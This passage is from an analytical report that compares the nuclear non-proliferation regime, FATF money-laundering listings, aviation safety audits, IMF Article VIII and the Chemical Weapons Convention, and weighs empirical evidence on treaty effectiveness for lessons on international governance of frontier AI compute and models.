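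Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) objected to Fuhrmann's article in the same journal, in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Kroenig's research concerns a narrower category, sensitive assistance, which includes help with producing bomb material. He argues that this help lets a state skip stages of design and learn from experienced scientists. If sensitive assistance explains most of the danger, suppliers can reduce the risk by withholding it while still selling ordinary reactors. Suppliers could not separate safe from dangerous assistance so easily if Fuhrmann is right about training and research reactors.

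Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A government that secretly wants a bomb has a reason to seek civilian help first, so the help may be a result of its plans rather than their cause. Fuhrmann's research on suppliers adds the complication that a powerful enemy may both lead a state to want nuclear weapons and make other governments keen to help it.

Miller found that states with nuclear energy programmes, meaning those producing electricity with reactors or building reactors to do so, were not significantly more likely to seek weapons. Among states that already had a weapons programme, those with nuclear energy were not significantly more likely to succeed. More than 15 countries have sought weapons since the first power reactor started up in the 1950s, but only Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan began after launching an energy programme.

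CleanTechnica's *Self-Styled “Pro-Nuclear Environmentalists” In Denial About Connections Between Nuclear Power & Weapons* points out that "not significantly more likely" does not mean equally likely. It quotes Miller's article as saying that the yearly chance of starting a weapons programme was more than twice as high in countries that had a power reactor or were building one.

A rough calculation shows how a doubled rate can be statistically insignificant. Suppose that 15 countries started weapons programmes, five of them with nuclear energy, and that countries with nuclear energy accounted for a fifth of all the years in the data (an invented figure). The yearly rate of starting weapons programmes would then be twice as high with nuclear energy as without it. But with only 15 cases, the 95 per cent margin of error would run from a rate about a third lower to one almost six times as high.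 Miller's result is therefore weak evidence that energy programmes are safe, though it is better evidence that their link to weapons programmes is not overwhelming.

Miller accepts that nuclear energy makes a bomb technically easier, but argues that two political effects offset this. A state with an energy programme buys equipment from foreign firms, has visible reactors and known scientists, and usually accepts safeguards, all of which help outsiders notice a secret weapons project. Its dependence on foreign trade also makes sanctions more costly. Because both effects come largely from deliberate policy, Miller suggests that the old fear of nuclear energy may have been partly self-defeating, because it led governments to build the controls that contained the risk.

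Civil nuclear help may also slow a weapons programme directly. Hymans (2011) uses the case of Yugoslavia under Tito to argue that such help can hamper the growth of a developing country's weapons capacity. Scientists with foreign training and contacts find it easier to leave, and a weapons project needs them more than it needs another research reactor.

None of these studies isolates the effect of joining the treaty. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to do so in 2016. Simply comparing members with non-members would exaggerate the treaty's effect, because most states that joined the NPT may never have wanted a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu adjusted for differences in states' willingness to join and still found that members were less likely to pursue weapons. This is consistent with Fuhrmann's earlier work, since technology can raise the chance of a weapons programme while the treaty's promises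 and inspections lower it. The net effect depends on what technology a state receives and how closely others watch it.

### South Africa

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, using uranium from an enrichment plant that inspectors had never visited. It dismantled them before joining the NPT in July 1991. The United States had earlier supplied a research reactor under Atoms for Peace, but that reactor was under safeguards and did not produce the material for the bombs.

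South Africa probably disarmed mainly for reasons other than the treaty. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the white minority government was preparing to give up power. This is a clear selection effect. South Africa joined the treaty because it no longer wanted the weapons, so the risk had fallen before it joined.

Membership gave other states a way to check whether South Africa had given up its weapons. South Africa did not reveal its former weapons programme when it joined, and President F. W. de Klerk disclosed it only in March 1993. His government then let IAEA inspectors visit the sites, interview staff and study the enrichment plant's records. The inspectors compared past production with the remaining uranium and found no sign that South Africa had kept any weapons, although gaps in old records left some uncertainty. South Africa kept its highly enriched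 uranium under safeguards, which made it harder to build new weapons unnoticed.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, when the Soviet Union was offering it power reactors, but delayed its safeguards agreement until 1992. The Soviet power reactors never arrived. By 1992, North Korea had its own reactor at Yongbyon, which was well suited to making plutonium. It was similar to a British design whose details Britain had published in the 1950s. The Soviet Union had also supplied a research reactor and trained North Korean scientists. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, sharing technology with North Korea and Iran laid the foundation for today's proliferation concerns.

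North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from spent fuel once, in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the site that suggested it had done so several times, so it had probably made more plutonium than it admitted. Satellite images also showed two possible waste sites that it had not declared. When the IAEA asked to inspect them in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

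A 1994 deal with the United States postponed the crisis. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material. The reactors were never finished, and the deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

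Roberts finds that, among the cases he reviewed, the IAEA detected violations only in North Korea. But the agency had no power to enter the disputed sites by force, and the UN Security Council did not impose major sanctions until 2006. North Korea's membership gave other governments about a decade of warning and bargaining, but it did not make the country return its knowledge, reactor or plutonium when it left.

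Enforcement may be harder now than in the 1990s, when the major powers still cooperated fairly often against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Quincy Institute says this cooperation has faltered and calls Russia and China spoilers of efforts to counter proliferation.

### India's waiver

India could not join the NPT as a nuclear-weapon state because its first test came after the 1967 cut-off. It tested again in 1998 and refused to give up its weapons to join as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The NSG's 1992 rule therefore kept it out of most nuclear trade, which left its reactors short of uranium.

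In 2005 the United States and India began negotiating an exception. Under a plan published in 2006, India would place 14 of its 22 power reactors, including some still under construction, under permanent IAEA safeguards by 2014. Six were already under safeguards or due to be, so the deal added eight. India also accepted an Additional Protocol, promised to follow NSG export rules and said it would continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. In September 2008 the NSG agreed to let its members sell India fuel and reactors for the inspected sites.

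The other eight power reactors stayed outside inspection, as did the fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium suitable for weapons. India's military research reactors, its enrichment work and the plutonium it had already made also stayed outside. India kept the right to decide whether future reactors it built would be civilian or military.

Critics argued that inspected imports could still help India's weapons programme. Suppose, with invented numbers, that India mines 100 units of uranium a year and uses 80 for electricity and 20 for weapons. It then imports 50 units for its inspected power reactors. Inspectors can confirm that all 50 stay there, but the imports free 50 units of India's own uranium. India could then use 70 units for weapons instead of 20, without diverting any imported fuel.

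They also objected to what other states would conclude from the waiver. Members had given up weapons partly in exchange for peaceful technology, and India now had both. Pakistan asked for similar treatment. In 2010 it emerged that China would build two more reactors in Pakistan without a waiver, on the grounds that an older agreement covered them.

Defenders of the deal replied that more than 30 years of restrictions had not stopped India's weapons programme. They argued that India was not going to disarm, so without the deal it would still have nuclear weapons, but with fewer reactors under inspection and no promise to follow common export rules. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, supported the deal for similar reasons.

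Both arguments have some force because they concern different risks. The deal probably reduced the chance that India's civilian material or exports would help someone else build a bomb. It did little to limit India's own arsenal, which has grown since 2008 but might have grown without imported uranium too. The damage to the regime is harder to measure. No wave of withdrawals followed, but the NSG had shown that it would waive its main condition for a state that the United States wanted as a partner.

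The ozone treaty required full compliance before its parties could trade with a non-party state, whereas India received nuclear trade for complying in part.

### What carries over to AI

Several features of AI make the nuclear bargain look attractive as a model. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that training a frontier model requires large, visible and expensive infrastructure. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. He proposed letting only states with certified regulation import advanced chips. As of December 2026, no treaty establishes such a rule.

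Inspectors can count chips, and the number of chips limits how large a training run can be in a given time. Belfield describes 10²⁶ FLOP as a common threshold for extra scrutiny in 2024 (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer). President Trump has since revoked one of the rules that used it, a 2023 US executive order. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days, so a developer would need roughly 32,000 such chips to reach the threshold in that time. An inspector who knows that a country has only 5,000 of them can rule out a 90-day run of that size.

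A limit on chips is less reliable than a limit on plutonium. A developer could use 16,000 chips for twice as long, or rent others abroad. A bomb also needs a rough minimum amount of plutonium, while better training methods keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires, so a number of chips that is safe one year may be too many the next.

This kind of accounting does not work for trained models. Taking plutonium from a store leaves less in it, but copying a model's weights (the parameters it learned in training) leaves the original file unchanged, so an inventory shows nothing missing. South Africa could put its uranium under seal, but a state that promised to delete a dangerous model could not prove that it had kept no copy.

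| What a state receives | Can inspectors count it? | What would misuse look like? | Can the supplier take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fuel | Yes, by weight | A shortfall, if large enough to measure | Only with the state's cooperation |
| AI chips | Yes, one by one | Missing chips, or a prohibited run on chips still in place | Only with the state's cooperation |
| Model weights | No | Possibly no trace | No |
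| Know-how | No | Possibly no trace | No |
| Use of chips over the internet | Yes, through the supplier's records | Suspicious activity on the supplier's machines | Yes, by ending access |

Chips that are misused where they are installed pose the harder problem for inspectors. A nuclear supplier can sell a power reactor and refuse to sell an enrichment plant, but a chip supplier cannot make that separation because the same AI chips can do civilian and military work. Inspecting only the imported chips would not be enough either, because a state could use those for civilian work and move its own chips to a military project, as with India's uranium.

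Inspection might spread AI know-how. Trager and colleagues warn that states could try to use a monitoring organisation to gain access to frontier laboratories' technology. Their certification scheme would therefore have each country's own regulator inspect its companies. This protects secrets better than the IAEA's approach of sending inspectors into facilities, but it relies more on each government's honesty. North Korea's false nuclear declaration, for example, came to light because outside inspectors took their own samples.

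By Miller's argument, technical access could still lower risk, because a state that depends on foreign chips, maintenance and software has more to lose from breaking the rules, and its suppliers have more chances to notice. The effect would be strongest if the state used chips in the supplier's data centres, where the supplier could cut off a prohibited run. It would be weaker for chips on the state's own soil, which would keep working for years after a break with the regime, as the Yongbyon reactor did. Dependence on suppliers would give little protection once the state had a dangerous model, because it could run the model on far fewer chips than training it would take.

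## How states are graded against money-laundering and aviation standards

Standards against money laundering have reached almost every country without requiring them to sign a treaty, whereas the ozone and nuclear treaties bound only the states that accepted them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments created in 1989, writes these standards, sends experts to check how well each state meets them, and publishes the names of the weak ones. It has about 40 members and cannot legally punish any country. The pressure comes from banks and investors, who may treat a listed country as a riskier place to do business. Trager and colleagues used this system and the aviation regime as models for their proposed international AI organisation.

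FATF's standards set out what governments should require of their banks. Under the "know your customer" rules, for example, a bank must verify who its customers are and look more closely at risky ones. Most governments had no say in writing these rules and belong only to regional bodies whose members have promised to follow FATF's standards. The political scientist Julia Morse, speaking about her book on the lists, called this a very unequal system that began with coercion.

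### The first blacklist

In FATF's early years, its founders relied on members reviewing one another. They did not set out to coerce states, and they could not even agree on a "white list" of states with good controls, as Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) recount in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*.

In 2000, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) began naming "non-cooperative countries and territories". Within two years it had listed 23, none of which was a member at the time. By 2006 all had come off the list, and FATF suspended the process, largely because of strong criticism from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. FATF claimed success, but Case-Ruchala and Nance describe a mixture of full compliance, partial compliance and continued non-compliance.

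The current system, which dates from 2010, ties listing to a published evaluation, and FATF applies it to its own members too. Turkey, a member, reformed so slowly that FATF threatened to suspend it, according to Morse.

### One cycle, from evaluation to removal

A cycle starts with an evaluation, in which experts from other governments and international bodies read a state's laws, visit the country and give it two sets of grades. One set is for technical compliance, meaning whether the state has the laws and powers that FATF's 40 recommendations call for. The other grades effectiveness from high to low on 11 outcomes, based on how well the system works in practice.

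A state with enough failing grades can be listed, but it first gets time to improve. If it does too little, FATF puts it on the grey list, officially called "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". According to FATF (2026), a listed state has committed to an action plan with agreed deadlines for fixing the problems. Once FATF judges the plan substantially complete, a team visits to confirm that the reforms are real, and the members then decide whether to remove the state from the list.

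Monaco recently spent about 28 months on FATF's grey list. It joined in June 2024, and by mid-October 2026 FATF had found that it had substantially completed its plan, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026). FATF removed it on 30 October, as Brodie (2026) reported in *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*. Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo came off the list the same day.

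FATF also added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea to the list in February and, according to the U.S. Treasury (2026), Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina in June. It has warned Vietnam, which is still on the list, to make tangible progress by February 2027.

FATF's blacklist is for the most serious cases and contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, such as restricting financial dealings with them. For Myanmar, it asks only for closer checks, though it may call for countermeasures there too.

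Grey-listing carries no such call, and National Law Review points out that it does not by itself oblige American banks to apply extra checks to every customer with a link to the country. Banks still have reason to be careful, because regulators fine them for poor screening. Standard Chartered, for example, paid $1.1 billion over money laundering and sanctions breaches. According to Morse, the list gives banks a clear signal that is easy to add to their risk models. Customers in listed countries then face delays and higher costs, and some banks stop serving them. Banks in those countries respond by lobbying their own governments for stricter regulation, which banks rarely do.

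### Whether listing speeds up legal change

Laws against terrorist financing are the best evidence that listing works. Morse counts fewer than ten countries with such laws in 2001, about 20 with strong ones in 2009, and more than 100 about six years later. In September 2001 the UN Security Council had ordered every state to criminalise terrorist financing, but this binding duty produced few strong laws over the next eight years. The rapid increase came after FATF issued its first list under the current system in February 2010.

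*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) concludes that listing significantly increased the number of states with these laws because it led banks to move resources elsewhere. The timing supports this, but the totals alone do not show how much the list contributed. FATF picks states with weak laws, and those states have the most left to change. It also tells unlisted governments what to fix through its evaluations. Still, FATF had been publishing evaluations for years before 2010, so advice alone does not easily explain the sudden rise.

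In the Philippines, the threat of a harsher listing seems to have mattered more than the grey list itself. According to Morse, lending by foreign banks changed little when the country was first grey-listed but fell sharply when FATF threatened to list it at a higher level. Companies that handle money sent home by Filipinos abroad became important supporters of reform.

### Whether money leaves listed countries

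If fear of losing money drives these reforms, listing should reduce the money coming in. The largest estimate of this effect comes from Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper. Its main model covers 81 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, of which 28 were grey-listed at some point. In simplified form, the model is

capital inflow (% of GDP) = α × listed + controls + the country's usual level + error

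where "listed" equals 1 around the time of listing and 0 otherwise, so α is the effect of listing. The difficulty is choosing the controls, since interest rates, commodity prices and many other things also move capital. Kida and Paetzold assembled 2,842 candidate variables and used a machine-learning method called double-selection lasso to choose among them. It first picks the variables that best predict inflows and then those that best predict listing. An ordinary regression with both sets of variables then estimates α.

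Inflows fell by an estimated 7.6 per cent of GDP, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4.6 to 10.5. This estimate counts the three quarters on either side of FATF's announcement as "listed". With one quarter on either side, the estimated fall is 4.8 per cent of GDP. Both windows include time before the announcement, when investors may have been anticipating the listing or reacting to the same problems that led to it. The controls reduce this difficulty but cannot remove it if important problems are missing from the data.

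*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a newer working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, tries to isolate the effect of the announcement itself by comparing flows just before and just after publication. It finds a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Its broader estimates, covering the surrounding quarters, range from 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $10 billion a quarter, that would be a loss of $130 million to $260 million in inflows, compared with $760 million on the IMF paper's main estimate. Countries recover only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after removal, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

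Other researchers find no effect. Morse's 2019 article reported that listing reduced foreign banks' liabilities by around 15 per cent. Case-Ruchala and Nance re-examined the data and found that the analysis dropped every observation with a missing control variable, which cut the number of listed countries from 47 to ten. They removed the controls, which had made little difference to the result in the small sample, and this restored all 47 countries. The effect was then no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They found no effect on portfolio investment either.

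Part of the disagreement may come from what each study measures. Kida and Paetzold measure the flow of new money, while bank liabilities are a stock built up over years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's foreign bank liabilities equal 40 per cent of its annual GDP and that listing cuts inflows by 2 per cent of quarterly GDP, all of it through banks. One quarter's loss is then 0.5 per cent of annual GDP, or 1.25 per cent of the stock. A change that small is easy to miss in noisy data, though a full year of such losses would be easier to detect.

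The evidence therefore supports a modest financial penalty better than a large one, and Lagarda and Verastegui find that it falls mainly on emerging economies and countries that are more open to trade. Governments may also reform because they expect a heavy penalty. That expectation can lead them to change their laws even if no such penalty would follow, but it may fade if listed countries keep finding that little happens.

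### Laws passed and money laundering reduced

None of these studies shows that listing reduces crime. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their results concern financial flows, not money laundering. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) report estimates that authorities intercept or confiscate between 0.1 and 1.1 per cent of illicit funds. They add that these figures leave out deterrence, which may stop some crimes and make others more expensive. Nobody can directly measure how much money is laundered, because launderers hide what they do. By contrast, air samples taken abroad revealed the CFC-11 that illegal factories released.

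Critics argue that many states adopt the rules on paper and enforce them weakly. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this by posing as customers and emailing thousands of requests to firms around the world that set up companies. They asked for the kind of anonymous company that can hide criminal money. Almost half of the replies did not ask for the identification that international standards required. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States. A country's reputation or law was therefore a poor guide to whether its firms would comply.

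Complying only on paper can also be a rational response to being listed, because a government can pass a law in months, while training investigators and prosecutors takes years. Lagarda and Verastegui cite work by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues arguing that listing can cost developing countries significant money and trap them in cycles of superficial compliance.

FATF has graded effectiveness as well as laws since it revised its method in 2013, and the current round of evaluations gives effectiveness more weight. Countries that fall short receive a list of key actions to complete within three years, according to FATF (2025). Countries find it harder to earn good effectiveness grades through legislation alone, but the grades still depend on evidence such as prosecutions and seized assets. This evidence shows how active the authorities are, and a country with many prosecutions may simply have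 a lot of crime.

The grades show how far practice lags behind the rules. In the world's least developed countries, evaluators gave a low effectiveness rating to 84 per cent of the outcomes they assessed, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. IFC Review's *A united front* reports that more than a third of these countries have been on the grey list. RUSI's *The FATF Gains Momentum in Breaking Africa's Cycle of Grey Listing* warns that disrupting foreign funds can seriously damage economies with little money of their own for development. A penalty gives such a government a reason to improve but may also take away some of the money it needs to do so.

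In response, FATF has given priority to higher-income countries in its listing criteria since June 2024. In October 2026 its members also agreed to tailor assessments for countries with little capacity, so that those countries can start with the most important reforms, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

### How aviation grades oversight

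In aviation, states are bound by a treaty and are also graded. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, they must recognise one another's aircraft and pilot certificates that meet minimum international standards. Nearly every state belongs to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets those standards. A passenger's safety can therefore depend on how carefully a foreign government licensed the pilot and inspected the aircraft.

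ICAO began compulsory audits of its members in 1999. Its auditors examine each state's oversight of aviation and leave the inspection of individual airlines to national authorities. They check whether the state has adequate laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working system for licensing pilots and investigating accidents. ICAO gives the state a percentage score based on the results and can issue a separate warning if it finds an urgent problem, but it cannot ground an airline.

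The United States can restrict access to its own market when a country falls short of aviation standards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started assessing foreign aviation authorities in 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York. It uses ICAO's standards but decides for itself whether a country meets them. If a country fails, its airlines can usually keep their existing American routes but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight numbers. Mexico was under these restrictions from 2021 to 2023.

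The two systems can produce different results. ICAO issued an urgent warning about Thailand in 2015 and withdrew it in 2017. The FAA also downgraded Thailand in 2015 but did not restore its rating until 2025. A country may therefore satisfy ICAO and still lack full access to the US market.

The consequences of a failed FAA assessment are also more predictable than those of grey-listing, because the rules specify them and they do not depend on how banks react. But they matter only to countries whose airlines fly to the United States or want to.

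It is hard to tell from accident records whether the ratings make flying safer. Even if poorly rated states have more accidents per flight, weak oversight may not be the only cause, because these states are often poorer and may have older aircraft and worse airports. Accidents are also rare. In an invented example, suppose a state has 50,000 flights a year and averages one serious accident per 500,000 flights. It has about a 61 per cent chance of going five years without one. If the accident rate doubled, the chance would still be about 37 per cent. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of good oversight, so auditors have to examine the oversight directly.

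If a state fails an audit because it has too few trained inspectors, losing market access does not give it more. ICAO therefore also helps the states it audits to draft rules and train staff. Kyrgyzstan received such help after an audit in 2016, but the European Union kept its 2006 ban on Kyrgyz airlines for years afterwards.

### What a grading system for AI would need

A grading system for frontier AI would first need a standard that evaluators can test. They could check whether a state has a licensing law and a regulator with trained staff and the power to enter data centres. They could also copy Findley and his colleagues by trying to rent a large amount of compute under a false name to see whether anyone asks questions. It would be harder to judge whether a regulator could recognise a dangerous model, because that depends on technical tests that keep changing.

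Paper compliance becomes more dangerous if a good grade brings access to chips. Suppose, in the risk test set out earlier, that a state has an 80 per cent chance of passing the required law and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance of enforcing it. The real chance of compliance, q, is 0.4. With the invented numbers from that test, access to chips would raise the risk from 0.020 to 0.021. An evaluator who looked only at the law would take q to be 0.8 and expect the risk to fall to 0.012.

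Grading also depends on a market that outsiders cannot do without. Monaco lives partly from international finance, so it had a strong reason to get off the grey list. Iran and North Korea were already largely cut off from Western banks, so they had less to lose from a bad grade. The states most likely to ignore a grade may therefore include some of those that worry other governments most. In AI, the equivalent would be access to chips, data-centre services and customers abroad, and a state with its own supply of these would have less to lose.

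Banks act on FATF's lists partly because their own regulators may fine them if they ignore a risky customer. The ozone treaty's trade bans relied on governments to block the goods. For AI grades to work like FATF's, governments would have to put a similar duty on companies that sell chips or rent out compute. Without it, a company could gain business by serving countries its competitors avoid.

States that lack the capacity to meet the standards would need help before they faced penalties. Training inspectors, drafting laws and lending experts to a regulator would add less risk than supplying chips. A government that cannot yet inspect its data centres could therefore receive help with inspection first, and more compute once evaluators had seen its regulator at work.

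## Whether joining a treaty changes what a state does

The ozone, nuclear and money-laundering regimes each had special circumstances, such as cheap substitutes for CFCs or banks that feared fines. Researchers can compare treaties on many subjects to study whether joining one usually changes what a state does.

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest attempt to measure what treaties do. The researchers searched 24,096 records for statistical studies of treaties' effects and found 224, of which 82 gave enough detail to combine. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with a member of the team. The treaties dealt with the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, or trade and finance.

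The original studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and economic growth. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. Only trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects their negotiators intended. In the other five fields, the average effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

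Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. In other fields, treaties did better if they provided for enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, the team's summary for policymakers, that complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules made no measurable difference. The review's plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, already included comparisons by policy field and enforcement, so the team did not choose these after seeing the results.

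Pooling such different treaties has limits because a Z-statistic depends on both the size of an effect and the precision of the study. Suppose two treaties each reduce a problem by 5 per cent, with a standard error of 1 percentage point in one study and 5 in the other. Their Z-statistics are 5 and 1, although the treaties worked equally well. Trade researchers often have decades of yearly figures for many countries, which may raise the Z-statistics for trade treaties. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that a result near zero can also mean that researchers have too little evidence.

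Any bias in the original studies also affects the averages. For example, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for breaking them. But nearly every state has ratified this convention, so researchers have few non-members to compare with its members. The finding on enforcement is also open to bias, because governments may accept penalties only in treaties they already expect to obey.

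### The dispute over IMF Article VIII

Selection effects, which Fuhrmann and Lupu faced with the nuclear treaty, are clearest in a dispute about foreign currency. A government that accepts Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty promises not to restrict payments for imports, foreign interest and similar transactions. Members can delay this promise indefinitely but cannot withdraw it. The Fund offers no direct reward for signing and rarely punishes violations.

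*International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000) assembled data on 133 countries, which *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) later reanalysed. States restricted payments in 26 per cent of the yearly observations if they had signed and in 76 per cent if they had not.

Almost the same gap could appear even if the treaty had no effect. Suppose that 50 governments favour open payments and restrict them 20 per cent of the time, while 50 others restrict them 80 per cent of the time. Signing does not change how often any government restricts payments, but 45 of the first group sign and only five of the second. Signatories will then restrict payments 26 per cent of the time and non-signatories 74 per cent.

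Simmons therefore used a regression to compare states with and without the commitment, controlling for growth, trade shocks, past restrictions and other measurable factors. The estimated chance that a state restricted payments was 87 per cent without the commitment and 69 per cent with it. The difference peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a state had last restricted payments and faded after about five years. Simmons concluded that governments kept the commitment in order to protect their reputation with investors.

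But a regression can control only for what researchers measure. A government that has come to believe in open markets may both sign Article VIII and avoid restrictions, and no dataset records that belief directly. To allow for this, von Stein used a selection model, which in simplified form is

sign if a + μ > 0

restrict payments if b + ε > 0

Here a and b are the measured influences on each decision, and μ and ε are the unmeasured ones. The model estimates the correlation between μ and ε, which was −0.53 among signatories, so the unmeasured factors that led states to sign also made them less likely to restrict payments. An ordinary regression wrongly counts their effect as an effect of the treaty. With the correction, the model estimates that signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a state lifted them and by almost nothing after that.

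The timing also suggested selection. Among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent over roughly the four years before signing. The Fund generally urged governments to sign only once they had removed most of their restrictions.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can select willing states and still hold them to their promises later. Governments may also have removed restrictions because they planned to sign, in which case the treaty also caused some of the earlier change. When they ran von Stein's model without the selection correction, the estimated effect one year after the last restriction was 16.4 points, compared with 12.9 with the correction. Selection therefore explained only a small part of the fall from 27 points to 13. Most of the fall came from other modeling choices,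 especially how the model accounted for the time since a state's last restriction.

Simmons and Hopkins preferred matching, which pairs each signatory with a very similar state that did not sign. They found matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories and estimated an effect of 24.2 points in the year after signing. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 3.9 to 43.1, so the effect could have been small. Matching also cannot rule out hidden differences within the pairs, although Simmons and Hopkins included measures of how much a government generally favoured open markets.

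A later reanalysis partly supported both sides. Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, allowed for hidden factors but made less rigid assumptions than von Stein about how they were related. They estimated that signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 5.9 percentage points among signatories, and that the effect lasted about ten years. Among states that had not signed, they estimated that signing would have reduced the chance by 10.5 points.

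If that pattern holds for AI, the states hardest to bring into an agreement may be those whose behaviour would change most. But this is only a prediction about states that chose not to sign, and a government pushed into signing might behave differently from one that volunteered. The Article VIII evidence also concerns a rule whose violations the IMF could see and publish. A government that broke an AI agreement with a secret training run would risk much less of its reputation.

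### Why high compliance may mean little

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised a broader version of this problem in 1996. Other scholars had observed that states usually keep their treaties and concluded that enforcement was rarely needed. Downs and his colleagues replied that many treaties require little change from states. They measured a treaty's depth by how much it changes what states would have done without it. Companies could comply fully with an AI agreement that required them to publish safety policies they already published, without making anyone safer.

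Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement because states gain more by breaking them. Suppose a government gains 1 by breaking a shallow rule and 10 by breaking a deep one. The other parties have an 80 per cent chance of catching it and can impose a penalty of 3, so the expected penalty is 2.4. The government therefore keeps the shallow rule and breaks the deep one. To deter that, the parties would need a penalty above 12.5. Perfect compliance with the shallow rule would therefore be weak evidence that the same parties could enforce a strict limit on frontier training.

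This may also help explain why Hoffman and colleagues found that enforcement helped in fields such as security and the environment. Their trade results fit the argument less well, because trade treaties worked with or without formal penalties. But trading partners can often retaliate on their own, and a government that breaks its word may lose investors, as Simmons argued about Article VIII.

### A small strict regime or a large weak one

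If every party must accept the same rule, adding reluctant states can weaken it. Suppose there are ten equally dangerous states. Three would accept a rule that reduces the risk from each of them by 9 units, three would accept a reduction of at most 5, and four would accept at most 2.

| Arrangement | States covered | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| One weak rule (2) | 10 | 20 |
| One strict rule (9) | 3 | 27 |
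| One middling rule (5) | 6 | 30 |
| Each state accepts its own limit | 10 | 50 |

In 1998, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued for starting with the committed states and admitting others once they are willing to cooperate as deeply. In the example, the first three states would adopt the strict rule. If two of the middle group later accepted it, the total reduction would rise to 45. If all ten had joined at the start, the reluctant states could have voted against tightening the weak rule. The European Union expanded in a similar way, from six founders to a much larger group whose new members had to adopt its existing law.

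Michael Gilligan used a mathematical model in 2004 to show that the trade-off between breadth and depth arises when a treaty sets one policy for everyone. If states can accept different obligations, a reluctant state can join without lowering the standard for the rest, as in the last row of the table. The model does not measure how often real treaties avoid the trade-off, but the ozone treaty took a similar approach by giving developing countries ten more years to meet its limits.

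Poirier and Hoffman report that treaties had smaller effects when more countries negotiated them, though they call the pattern only suggestive. Poirier told Nautilus that smaller groups may already think alike or feel more accountable to one another. Treaties negotiated through economic organisations also had larger effects than those negotiated through UN agencies. A treaty's subject could explain part of both patterns, since human rights agreements tend to come from large UN forums and many economic agreements from smaller ones.

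In AI, the most dangerous developer might be in one of the four reluctant states. The strict regime would then do nothing to reduce the risk from that developer, while even the weak rule would reduce it a little. If states had different obligations, developers could also move to the states with the loosest ones. Common minimum rules on dangerous training and security against theft would limit this, even if richer states accepted stricter ones.

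### Chemical weapons and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans its 193 parties from making, keeping or using chemical weapons and requires them to declare and destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects military sites and parts of the civilian chemical industry. The only states outside the convention are Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan, which have not signed it, and Israel, which has signed but not ratified it.

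The convention also restricts trade with non-parties. Parties may not send them chemicals from its first list, which covers nerve agents and other chemicals with few civilian uses. Since 2000, the convention has also banned trade with non-parties in chemicals from its second list, such as thiodiglycol, which can be used to make ink or mustard gas. For the third list, which covers chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, an exporter needs only a written assurance that the buyer will use them peacefully and not pass them on.

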